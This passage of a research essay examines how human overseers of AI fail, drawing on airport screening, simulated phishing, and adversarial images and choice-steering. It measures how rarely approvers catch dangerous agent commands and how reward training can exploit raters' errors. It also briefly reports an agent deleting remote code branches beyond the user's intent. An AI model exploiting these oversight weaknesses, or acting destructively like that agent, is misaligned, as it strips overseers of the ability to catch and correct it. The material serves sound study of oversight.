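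Airport officers also miss more threats when threats are rare. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, officers examined five sets of X-rays, and threats were rare in all but the fourth. The officers were better at detecting threats in the fourth set, and the improvement continued into the fifth. Fatigue would have made them worse in the later sets, so their expectations more likely explain the change.

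People have to learn that targets are rare before they can adjust to it. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in criterion when people heard after every item whether they had been right. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) found the prevalence effect with this kind of feedback, but no reliable effect on misses without it. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and start counting borderline examples when clear ones become scarce.

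Raters who never find out whether their judgements were correct may therefore be less affected than the laboratory figures suggest. People who approve commands do get crude feedback, because usually nothing bad happens after they allow one.

This weakness is exploitable because the overseen system's own behaviour determines how rare its failures are. As training makes a model's bad answers rarer, raters may miss a growing share of those that remain.

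### Fake threats at airports

Real bombs almost never pass through a checkpoint, so an airport can't learn from ordinary work how many its officers would miss. Many airports use seeded tests instead, which means placing known bad items among the real ones. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), describe how the system, called threat image projection, works:

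1. The airport keeps a library of X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other threats. Each of the two libraries in the study held about 1,000.
2. While an officer screens passengers' bags, the system adds a random threat image at a random position to between 1% and 4% of the X-rays.
3. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a fake. If so, the officer checks the same bag again without it. If not, staff inspect the bag.
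4. The system records each fake as detected or missed, and the officer's score is the percentage detected.
5. Under European Union rules, officers who score below a threshold must take extra training. Some airports also reward or penalise officers for their scores.

It takes many tests to assess one person. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million tests of 728 airport officers and found that about 100 tests per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that the fakes were hard enough. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between officers and the rest from chance. Experts recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the individual. The standard formula, which fitted the airport's data, gives a single test a reliability of about 0.02 and puts the number needed to reach 0.8 at about 170. If approvers were similar, and one prompt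 in a hundred were a test, each approver would have to answer about 17,000 prompts to get a score that reliable.

The scores reflect real ability to some extent, because they predicted which officers would catch people the airport sent through with real prohibited items. But they probably make officers look better than they are. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 of these images and judged 34% to be unrealistic. Some fakes seemed to pass through other objects, such as the heel of a shoe. Others, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, were in places no attacker would choose. The problem affected 65% of fakes among loose items in trays, but only 8% of those in bags.

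Officers at that airport detected 88% of the fakes, but Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that such scores probably overestimate detection of real threats. Officers might learn to look for flaws in the image instead of weapons. The score also leaves out false alarms, so an officer can improve it by pressing the button more often.

### Whether seeded tests improve detection

Fake threats also make targets more common, which should reduce the prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). They asked students to find a letter T among Ls when only 10% of displays contained a T. Adding extra displays that contained a T, each followed by feedback, helped students find more Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms.

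The benefit did not extend to other targets. In a second experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other one.

Eye tracking in a third experiment suggests why. Without the extra displays, students missed 32% of targets, and in more than half of those misses they had never looked at the target. With the extra displays, they looked first at letters resembling the more common target, but did not look at more letters before giving up. If approvers behave the same way, seeding their work with destructive commands could make them better at noticing those commands but little better at noticing a data leak.

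Seeded tests may not be the best use of an overseer's time either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

### A seeded test of permission prompts

In Anthropic's seeded test of approvers, one dangerous command appeared partway through each person's coding session. The testers were professionals whom the company hired through a research vendor. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. The researchers changed only the text of the prompt, so nothing dangerous could run.

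Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. The standard error is √(0.136 × 0.864 / 1,053), about 1.06 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 11.5% to 15.7%. Chance can't explain the poor result, because even at the top of that range testers would still have approved more than four out of five dangerous commands.

The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This could equally be vigilance decline or the prevalence effect, because as people see more harmless prompts, they both get tired and come to expect prompts to be harmless. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers had seen 50 prompts, or whether the dangerous command was placed at random. If its position wasn't random, the testers who had already seen many prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

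Testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on, so fatigue is not the main problem. Frequent breaks could at best bring them back to that miss rate.

In real use, customers approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% in Anthropic's earlier post. Most of those commands are safe, but many users have stopped checking some or all of them. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

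By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Approving a plan is a different kind of decision, since a user may reject one because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous. Still, the prevalence effect would predict this contrast, because users often find something to change in a plan, which gives them a reason to read the next one.

The two sets of figures allow a rough estimate of sensitivity. If the testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, the same rate at which customers refuse prompts in general, then catching 13.6% of dangerous commands implies a sensitivity of about 0.8, well below the 1.4 for radiologists at work. At a sensitivity of 0.8, approvers strict enough to catch half of the dangerous commands would also refuse about 22% of the harmless ones.

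This estimate combines two groups of people, so it is only illustrative. But it suggests that many testers either did not read the command or did not understand it, rather than reading it and giving the agent the benefit of the doubt. If so, telling approvers to be stricter would mostly produce more false alarms.

### How far to trust the result

Developers protecting their own code might read more carefully than these testers did. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and they still approved nearly everything. The miss rate for working developers could be considerably lower than 86%, but it would have to be far lower for permission prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

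One item per tester is enough to estimate the group's average, but not to identify which testers are good at the job. The 143 people who refused may have been consistently careful, or they may have happened to be paying attention at that moment. Choosing them as approvers would help a company only if they were consistently careful.

The inserted commands could also have the same flaw as the unrealistic fakes at airports. A command unrelated to the current task should be easier to notice than one that seems to belong there, as real dangerous actions often do. For example, Anthropic's earlier post describes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after a user asked it to "clean up old branches". If the inserted commands were out of place, approvers may miss an even larger share of the real dangerous ones.

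The main reason for caution is that Anthropic sells the automated alternative and published the study when announcing that the automated check would become the default. The check blocked 89% of the same commands, including all but six of those the testers caught. This comparison depends heavily on which commands were chosen, since obvious ones favour a system trained to recognise them. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 risky actions from real sessions, compared with 11% in the study.

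The company also found that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This suggests the same conclusion, but users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and an AI model graded the harm.

The testers' own miss rate is less open to this doubt because it doesn't depend on how well the automated check performed. It could still be misleading if the commands were less clearly dangerous than Anthropic says. An independent team could check this by repeating the test with commands that other developers had rated for danger. Adding unusual but harmless commands would also let the team measure false alarms and find out whether approvers can tell these commands from dangerous ones.

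## What phishing tests show about testing people at work

Phishing is fraud in which criminals use emails to trick people into giving away sensitive information or helping them in some other way, such as by opening a malicious attachment. In simulated phishing, an organisation sends harmless imitations of these emails to its own staff and records who falls for them. These are seeded tests, like the fake threats at airports, but they go to people whose main job isn't detecting threats.

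Simulated phishing has probably produced the most field evidence on how people respond to deception during their normal work. Many employers run these tests routinely, partly to satisfy regulators and insurers, and the software records every click. Together, five of the studies below cover more than 100,000 employees. Earlier research was often far smaller. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists training experiments with as few as 36 people.

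### Why a click rate needs a measure of difficulty

A phishing test usually measures the click rate, the share of recipients who click on the link or attachment. The click rate is hard to interpret by itself, because some emails are much harder to recognise as phishing than others. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed ten simulated emails sent to staff at UCSD Health, a large medical centre in California. The click rate was 1.8% for an email about a password and 30.8% for one about holiday policy. The centre could therefore have cut its click rate from 31% to 2% by sending a different email, even if its staff had become no better at recognising phishing.

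The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Phish Scale to make click rates easier to interpret. Dawkins and Jacobs (2023), in *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*, explain how to rate an email:

1. Count the cues that might give the email away. There are 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, a display name that hides the sender's real address, and threatening language. Every instance counts, so three spelling mistakes are three cues. Up to 8 cues is "few", 9 to 14 is "some" and 15 or more is "many".
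2. Rate how well the email fits the recipients' work. Someone who knows that work gives a score of 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 to each of five elements. Four make the email more convincing: imitating a workplace process, being relevant to the job, matching current events, and raising concern about what happens if the recipient doesn't click. The fifth is training or warnings that the recipients have had. The rating is the sum of the first four scores minus the fifth. A rating of 10 or less is weak, 11 to 17 is medium and 18 or more is strong.
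3. Look up the difficulty:

| Cues | Weak fit | Medium fit | Strong fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Moderate | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Some | Moderate to least difficult | Moderate | Very difficult |
| Many | Least difficult | Moderate | Moderate |

Suppose 8% of staff click at company A and 12% at company B. Company A's email had 17 cues and scored 2, 2, 0 and 4 on the first four elements, minus 2 for training. Its rating of 6 makes it one of the least difficult. Company B's email had 5 cues and scored 8, 6, 4 and 4, minus 2 for training, for a rating of 20, which is very difficult.

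For *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) used the scale to sort 19 emails into three levels of difficulty and sent one email to each of 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. The click rate was 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. Company A's staff therefore clicked on easy emails 1.14 times as often as that firm's employees, while company B's clicked on hard ones only 0.8 times as often. If these ratios held for other emails, 5.6% of company B's staff would click on an easy email, compared with 8% of company A's, so company B's staff would be more careful despite their higher click rate.

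One firm's averages are a rough standard, and the scale has weaknesses. *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 cues on more than 50,000 Walmart employees, of whom 7.2% clicked and 16.8% reported the email. Preliminary survey results suggest that the type of cue made no difference to clicking. That is consistent with a scale that counts all cues equally, but it doesn't show which cues people notice. Rozema and Davis also question whether the scale will remain useful when AI can write phishing emails without the traditional mistakes.

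### Training and warnings

Organizations usually respond to a high click rate with training. In embedded training, an employee who falls for a simulated email immediately sees a page explaining the mistake. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) tested this at a company with more than 56,000 employees. Over 15 months, the company sent eight simulated emails to each of 14,733 people, and randomly chose half of them to see the training page if they fell for one.

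The half with training did worse. They clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the others, and took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, compared with 2,155. A questionnaire completed by 151 employees suggests a reason. Of those who remembered the training page, 43% said it made them feel safe and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails.

Ho and colleagues found a small benefit from embedded phishing training. Their eight-month trial randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups. Four groups received different kinds of training after clicking, and the fifth saw only an error page. The trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds. Employees who completed an interactive lesson later failed 19% less often than those who didn't finish one, but people who finish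 lessons may be more careful to begin with.

At the financial technology firm, where training came before the test, 10.5% of trained employees clicked, compared with 9.8% of untrained ones. The difference could easily be due to chance, because only 462 people were untrained.

Lain (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, suggests that where embedded training does help, it works by periodically reminding employees of the threat rather than through its content, which they rarely read. Other approaches may work better. In an experiment with 355 university students and staff, mindfulness training reduced susceptibility more than teaching additional rules did (*Breaking Bad Email Habits*, 2026).

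Warnings had a much larger effect. In the 15-month experiment, employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times. An equally large group who saw a short warning above each simulated email clicked 1,427 times, and a third group whose warnings also gave reasons clicked 1,289 times. Adding reasons made no significant difference. However, the company added these warnings only to its simulated emails, so they were never false alarms. A real filter would also flag harmless emails, and people might learn to ignore it.

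### Repeated exposure and collective reporting

In the first month at UCSD Health, 9.7% of employees failed a phishing test. By the eighth month, 56% had failed at least once. Employees received about 7.5 test emails each, and the average failure rate was about 12.7% per email. If everyone had been equally likely to fail each time, the share failing at least once would have been 1 - 0.873^7.5, or about 64%. The actual 56% is not far below that, so the failures were spread widely among employees. Hundreds of people passed the first seven tests and then failed the eighth.

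Having many employees also helps the defenders, because one alert employee can warn everyone else. Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if 100 employees received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes.

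Employees kept reporting suspicious emails throughout the 15 months, and those who learned that their reports were correct reported more. About 68% of reports were accurate, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. An automated filter handled most reports, leaving the company's IT staff with about 1.5 emails a day to check by hand. In the last five months, the reports exposed 252 large phishing campaigns by real attackers.

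Reports don't always come before the first click. Rozema and Davis examined 17 simulated emails that were both clicked and reported, and only nine were reported before anyone clicked. A later report can still protect people who haven't yet opened the email, but it doesn't help if one click is enough to do the damage.

### Phishing emails written by AI

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 staff at a German university. Generic emails had click rates of 3.7% when an AI system wrote them and 4.1% when a person did. AI-written emails personalised with public information about the recipient had a click rate of 10.0% and cost about three cents each. A researcher spent nearly 12 hours personalising 100 emails by hand and got 24 clicks from the 99 that arrived.

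Only people with public information online could receive personalised emails, so the groups that received personalised and generic emails aren't fully comparable. Some people with public information received generic emails instead, and their click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% depending on the subgroup. Personalisation therefore probably helped, but it may have raised the click rate by less than the near-tripling in the headline figures.

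In a smaller experiment, AI did as well as human experts at phishing. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 participants into four groups. The click rate was 12% in the control group, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% when a person assisted the AI. With about 25 people in each group, the 54% and 56% rates have margins of error of roughly 20 percentage points, so the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial difference between AI and the experts.

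Czybik and colleagues used models small enough to run on their own computers. In a brief trial, a commercial model described the recipients better, so stronger models may narrow the gap with human writers.

Personalisation works by making a message fit the recipient's circumstances. An AI agent's requests usually fit already, because the agent is working on a task that the overseer gave it.

### What carries over to AI oversight

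Seeded tests of approvers need difficulty ratings as much as phishing tests do. Without ratings, a company can't tell whether its approvers have improved or its test commands have become easier to spot. A scale for approvers could count the visible signs of danger in a prompt and rate how well the command fits the current task. Researchers would then have to check whether the ratings predict how often approvers miss a dangerous command, as Rozema and Davis did for phishing.

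The training trials are a reason to test overseers in their normal work. In one laboratory study that Ho and colleagues cite, volunteers spent 15 minutes on anti-phishing training, whereas more than three quarters of the training sessions at UCSD Health lasted less than a minute. A course that helps volunteers recognise bad AI answers could likewise fail when busy people take it. Trials also need an untrained group, because a change in the test items can easily hide the effect of training or be mistaken for it.

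Collective reporting could be useful where many people oversee the same system. If one developer reports a dangerous command, the company could hold similar requests from other users' agents until someone has examined them. This would work only if failures recur in a recognisable form, and it could not undo the first harmful action.

The main difference between AI overseers and employees in phishing tests is that overseers expect to judge. An employee reading email is trying to get other work done, with security a secondary concern. A rater's job is to evaluate answers, so a bad answer should be less likely to catch the rater off guard. But the employees at UCSD Health received one simulated phishing email a month, while a rater may judge items all day. Phishing trials therefore provide little evidence about fatigue from continuous judging, for which airport screening is a better comparison.

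Approvers fall between the two. A developer who wants a program to work may see a permission prompt as an interruption, much as an employee might see a security warning. Phishing results probably apply better to such approvers than to full-time raters.

Like airport officers' scores, click rates don't count false alarms. An employee who never opens an email gets a perfect score but would be useless as an overseer.

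### The ethics of testing workers covertly

Simulated phishing requires an employer to deceive its staff, usually without their consent to the particular test. The practical reason is that warnings change behaviour. Czybik and colleagues cite an experiment in which people clicked more often without a warning, and think that giving advance notice probably lowered the click rates in their own study.

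The deception has drawbacks. Ho and colleagues summarise research linking phishing tests to stress, lost time and lower confidence in dealing with threats, although employees who volunteered for interviews often viewed the tests favourably. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments can make staff distrust their company. Their partner company cancelled one simulated email imitating a fraud involving the chief executive after it caused confusion.

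Making tests more realistic can make them more intrusive. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes a scenario in which a university starts with simple phishing tests that it has told staff about. The administration finds these too easy, so the engineers train a language model on employees' correspondence to write more convincing emails. Each step has a security purpose, but the staff end up with much less privacy.

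The case for covert tests is that an organisation otherwise has little idea how often its safeguards fail until someone is harmed. An overseer whose miss rate nobody has measured may also take the blame for failures that most people would have missed. These benefits don't require the employer to identify or punish individuals, and researchers and employers have used several safeguards:

- **Notice and approval:** Czybik and colleagues told staff that tests were coming, but not exactly when, and explained them afterwards. The university's elected personnel council approved the tests, although staff could not opt out.
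- **Review of the content:** The same researchers checked every email and removed four. Rozema and Davis excluded distressing subjects such as family emergencies. At the organisation in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a committee reviews the emails before each campaign.
- **Protection from penalties:** UCSD Health assured employees that their results would not affect their jobs, and gave the outside researchers only anonymous data.
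- **Avoiding deception where possible:** For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), researchers asked participants to rate emails for suspiciousness instead of sending attacks to the people those emails targeted. This is safer, but it doesn't show what people would do at work.

Low-paid raters need stronger protection than most office staff, because they can hardly object to surveillance when their employer pays by the task and can stop offering work at any time. Companies could tell raters when they are hired that some items will be tests, pay them for the time the tests take, and use the results to evaluate the oversight protocol rather than individual raters.

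Penalising raters for a few misses would also be unfair because, as with airport officers, a handful of tests is too few to tell a careless person from an unlucky one. Raters who fear losing work over a missed test may reject more good answers to protect themselves, which would make the training data worse.

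## Altered images that change what people see

Phishing tests and seeded tests contain only items that somebody thought of. Researchers can look for unanticipated errors by having a computer search for inputs that cause them. Vision scientists have tried this with photographs, using a method first developed to find errors in neural networks, the trained statistical models behind most modern AI.

### What counts as an adversarial example

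An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier give a wrong answer, usually a photograph with a small change to its pixels. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) define it formally in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* If a classifier f correctly labels an image i as l, the changed image i + δ is an adversarial example when f(i + δ) ≠ l and the size of δ does not exceed a fixed limit ε. A targeted example must also make the classifier give a particular wrong label chosen beforehand.

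Without a limit on how much the image can change, anyone could make a person say "crocodile" by replacing a picture of bananas with a picture of a crocodile. A change of at most 1% of the brightness range at each pixel is enough to make an ordinary network label the bananas "crocodile", and such a change exists for practically any image and target label.

Wichmann and Geirhos argue that three familiar kinds of image do not show the same weakness in people:

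- **Hard images** are unaltered pictures that people often get wrong. Everyone makes some errors, and nobody has designed these.
- **Ambiguous images**, such as the drawing that looks like both a duck and a rabbit, have two readings from the start. Adversarial examples can begin with a perfectly clear picture.
- **Visual illusions** depend on a particular arrangement of shapes, so nobody can apply them to an arbitrary photograph.

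The "crocodile conjecture" is that people probably do not have adversarial examples in the strict sense. To refute it, an experimenter would have to alter a picture of bananas, changing no pixel by more than 1%, so that people choose "crocodile" over "banana" after looking straight at the bananas for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds.

The change doesn't have to be invisible. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that changing a person's answer means changing what they perceive, so requiring invisibility would rule out human adversarial examples by definition. A change larger than the 1% limit is also a problem for oversight if it leads an overseer to a wrong judgement.

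### Searching a model in place of a person

A network's output is a mathematical function of the pixels, so a computer can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the probability of each label. Together, these rates of change form the gradient. Repeatedly adjusting every pixel a little in the direction that favours the wrong label produces an adversarial example.

Nobody can calculate a gradient through a person. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so testing each one would take at least that many trials for a single step of the search. People's answers also vary between trials, which would hide the tiny effect of one pixel.

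Researchers get round this by searching a surrogate model, a computer model that stands in for the person. This can work because adversarial examples made for one network often cause errors in others, especially if the search uses several networks at once. The general procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a surrogate that responds to inputs somewhat as people do.
2. Search for small changes that move the surrogate's answer towards the target.
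3. Try the changed inputs on another model that played no part in the search, to check that they don't work only on the surrogate.
4. Show them to people, along with control inputs that contain equally large changes without the intended effect.

Only the last step provides evidence about people. If people make the predicted mistakes, the researchers have found a human weakness. A failed search doesn't prove that people are safe, because the surrogate may have been a poor model of them.

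### Brief viewing

Elsayed and colleagues used ten networks as stand-ins for human viewers, blurring the networks' input images roughly as the human eye does. They showed 38 people each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by patterns meant to interrupt further visual processing. Participants chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The changes, up to 32 levels on the 255-level brightness scale, were visible, but someone with time to look would generally still have given the original label.

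As a control, the researchers turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped pattern was just as strong but no longer lined up with the picture, and it altered the test networks' answers less than 1.5% of the time. People made more mistakes with the aligned pattern than with the flipped one, so poorer image quality can't explain the whole effect. A later paper, on an experiment with the same design and number of participants, puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

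In another condition, neither label was correct. A participant might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the targeted label more often than chance for all three pairs of categories.

Wichmann and Geirhos object that these conditions made errors likely. People were only about 75% accurate to begin with, and each pair consisted of related categories, such as broccoli and cabbage. The experiment therefore shows that the changes carry some meaning for people, but not that they could make someone see a crocodile in a picture of bananas.

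### The choice of images and answers

Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could guess which label a network would give to an apparently meaningless pattern, and reported that about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. With 48 labels to choose from, the average participant matched the network on only about 10% of the images, compared with 2% by chance. The original scoring method would have counted about 45% of participants as agreeing with the network even if they had all guessed at random.

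Dujmović and colleagues then varied the answers people could choose from. The network had labelled one pattern, which contained a bright orange curve, "volcano". Someone offered that label and three random ones might pick "volcano" just because of the colour. The researchers replaced the random labels with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which fit an orange curve equally well. Across ten such patterns, agreement with the network fell from 49.8% to 28.5% (chance was 25%). With some other sets of patterns, including ones resembling television static, agreement was no better than chance.

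These results suggest that participants used superficial features to eliminate unlikely answers. Dujmović and colleagues accept that Elsayed's altered photographs had a real effect on people, but emphasise how small it was compared with the effect on networks. To support a stronger claim, an experiment would need to rule out that the images or answers had been chosen to favour agreement between people and networks.

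### Unlimited viewing

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose which looked more like, for example, a cat. Both versions stayed on the screen until the participant chose. The original object couldn't determine the answer because it appeared in both versions.

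| People | The two versions of each photograph | Predicted version chosen (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 389 | One altered to look more like its own category, the other less | 53–55% |
| 396 | One altered towards a different category, the other with the same changes flipped left to right | 55–57% |
| 389 | Each altered towards a different wrong category | 55–57% |

The last experiment deals with part of Dujmović's criticism. Participants saw the same two pictures with two different questions, such as which was more like a cat and which was more like a truck. Their choices depended on the question, so they can't simply have preferred the sharper or stranger picture every time. But they still had to choose one, even if neither looked anything like a cat.

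The percentages in the table are averages over changes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness levels. With the smallest changes in the last experiment, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, while a network not used in the search chose it 85.3% of the time. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. When people only had to classify one altered picture, they made relatively few errors even with the largest changes.

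### A better surrogate

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reported far larger effects. Its surrogates were networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly generate adversarial examples and train the network to label them correctly. Researchers call these networks robust.

Gaziv and colleagues measured the size of a change to an image by squaring the change to each of its 150,528 numbers, adding the squares and taking the square root. Each number runs from 0 to 1, so a black image and a white one are 388 apart. Two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart. People can still recognise objects after random changes of up to 30, so the researchers concentrated on changes within that limit.

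Participants from a group of 119 people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. When the changes were meant only to move a picture away from its original category, about 90% of answers at a budget of 30 no longer matched that category. When the changes were meant to move it toward a particular target category, people chose the target about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes made with an ordinary network had almost no effect, and neither did blending in a real photograph of the target category within the same limit.

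This design addresses more of Dujmović's criticism. The researchers drew the starting pictures at random, used the same nine labels throughout and altered each picture towards all eight wrong categories, so they couldn't select convenient combinations. The method also worked on pictures from the internet and social media, for which people chose the target 55% of the time. But participants couldn't answer "none of these", which may have inflated the figures.

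These results don't refute the crocodile conjecture, because its limit is much stricter. Changing every number by 1% produces a change of size 0.01 × 388, or about 3.9. With the most effective surrogate, people chose the target more than 10% of the time only once the budget reached about 9.

### Why robust networks work better

An ordinary network relies partly on faint patterns that accompany a category in its training photographs but mean little to people. The search alters those patterns because that is the easiest way to change the network's answer, and people's answers stay the same. Adversarial training makes such patterns unreliable guides to the right label, so the network has to rely more on features that small changes can't easily disguise, such as shapes. People use these features too, so the changes needed to alter the network's answer are more meaningful to them.

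The match is still imperfect. Changes had to be about twice as large to mislead people as often as they misled a second robust network. The network with the most adversarial training was also a less effective surrogate than one with a moderate amount.

Brain recordings support this explanation. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) examined brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, and found that robust networks, unlike standard ones, represent small changes in a brain-like way. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026), in *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, obtained a similar result with sound. They synthesised sounds for which a standard and a robust network predicted different brain activity, then played them to people in a scanner. The robust network's predictions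 were substantially better in every auditory region tested, an advantage that did not appear with natural sounds. A search produces unusual inputs, so researchers can't choose a surrogate only by how well it predicts responses to ordinary ones.

### Whether the original label is still right

Suppose a search alters a photograph of a dog until most people call it a bird. They are wrong about what was photographed, but the search may have added features of a bird, so "bird" may be the right answer for the altered picture. *L-WISE* (2024), which uses similar changes to help people learn to classify moths and skin lesions, notes that such features could be described as "hallucinations".

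Elsayed and colleagues could call their participants' answers mistakes because people with unlimited time generally gave the original label. They warned that anyone trying to mislead people without a time limit would need a better standard of truth than human labelling. The case for calling an answer an error weakens as the altered picture becomes more convincing. The results of Gaziv and colleagues raise this problem. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the new answers weren't just due to a hurried glance.

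Tests of overseers can avoid the problem by using items with known correct answers, as the studies of cognitive bias did. For example, whether a program deletes the wrong files doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion.

### The limits of surrogates

Robust networks can still be poor predictors of human judgement. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) paired up four robust networks and used an image generator to make 1,008 images that the two networks in a pair labelled differently. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels, with no time limit. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time, while the networks predicted it only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images designed around them.

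The average for the four networks had to be 50%, because whichever label a person chose, one of the two networks had also chosen it. But a single network could have scored much higher than the rest. In simulations, a network whose judgements matched people's scored about 86% to 88%, and none of the four scored close to that.

Another 17 robust networks, none of them used to make the images, agreed with individual participants 67% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81% of the time. The networks' scores on standard robustness tests did not predict how closely they matched people.

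This is compatible with the large effects that Gaziv and colleagues found. A network can share enough features with people to guide a search from "dog" towards "bird" even if it draws the boundary between the two in a different place. Researchers therefore have to test the altered images on people every time, and cannot use the surrogate's error rate to estimate people's.

Training the surrogate on human answers can improve it. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, collected 246 people's readings of nearly 20,000 ambiguous handwritten digits. Training networks on these answers made their predictions about 20 percentage points more accurate, and further training on one person's answers added about 5 points for that person. The researchers then designed digits that two particular people should read differently, and tested them on 18 participants.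 Compared with the general set of digits, these split a pair between the two intended readings only 3 points more often, but when a pair did split, each person gave the reading predicted for them about 12 points more often. Some weaknesses therefore differ between people, and a second rater has a better chance of catching the errors they cause.

### Overseers who read text and code

None of these experiments tested people reading text or code, and the effects may not carry over. Slight changes throughout a picture can go unnoticed, but changing a text means changing whole words or symbols, which a reader can inspect. A reviewer can also reread a passage, look up a claim or run a program. The large effects on single pictures came from viewing times of less than a second, and the effects with unlimited viewing were small. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial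 attacks* (2025) extended the approach to text by testing people and automatic classifiers on deceptive statements that language models had rewritten to seem truthful.

Altered images therefore pose little direct threat to someone who spends ten minutes reviewing a program. They matter more for overseers who judge pictures, such as raters whose comparisons train an image generator. If the alterations made those raters like one kind of picture better even 52% of the time, training could more than double the odds of that kind of picture, by the same calculation as for the 53% preference in RLHF. Each rater would still feel that the choice was arbitrary.

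The search procedure is more relevant to text than the pictures are. In RLHF, the reward model is a surrogate for human raters, and training searches for answers that it scores highly. Some answers score highly only because of the reward model's own errors, and these would not impress a person, just as image changes designed for an ordinary network did not affect people. Other answers score highly because the reward model has learned the raters' errors, and these would mislead the raters too. If text is like images in this respect, a more accurate reward model would have many fewer errors of its own, but those that remained would be more likely to mislead people. The procedure can also use surrogates for how people choose and learn, which do not depend on the details of human vision.

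## Choices steered by an adversary trained on human behaviour

An overseer who works with an AI agent makes a long series of decisions, rather than judging a single altered photograph, and the results of earlier decisions affect later ones. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, looked for weaknesses in how people learn from the results of their choices. Like the vision researchers, they used a surrogate, but they searched it for weaknesses by training a second AI system, the adversary, to steer people over many turns.

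### Training against a model of people

The surrogate was a recurrent neural network, which reads events one at a time and keeps a running summary of them. The adversary learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The framework has four steps:

1. People do a task under ordinary conditions, with no adversary, and the researchers record every choice.
2. The researchers train the network to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices, the rewards these earned and what is on the screen.
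3. They freeze the network, so that it stops learning, and have the adversary play against it thousands of times. The adversary decides what the simulated person sees or receives, and earns a reward when that person's choices serve its goal.
4. New people do the task with the trained adversary in control. The network no longer makes choices, but it can keep track of each person's history to help the adversary decide what comes next.

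The adversary also has a budget, because without one it could pay people only when they chose a particular option, and they would be right to prefer that option.

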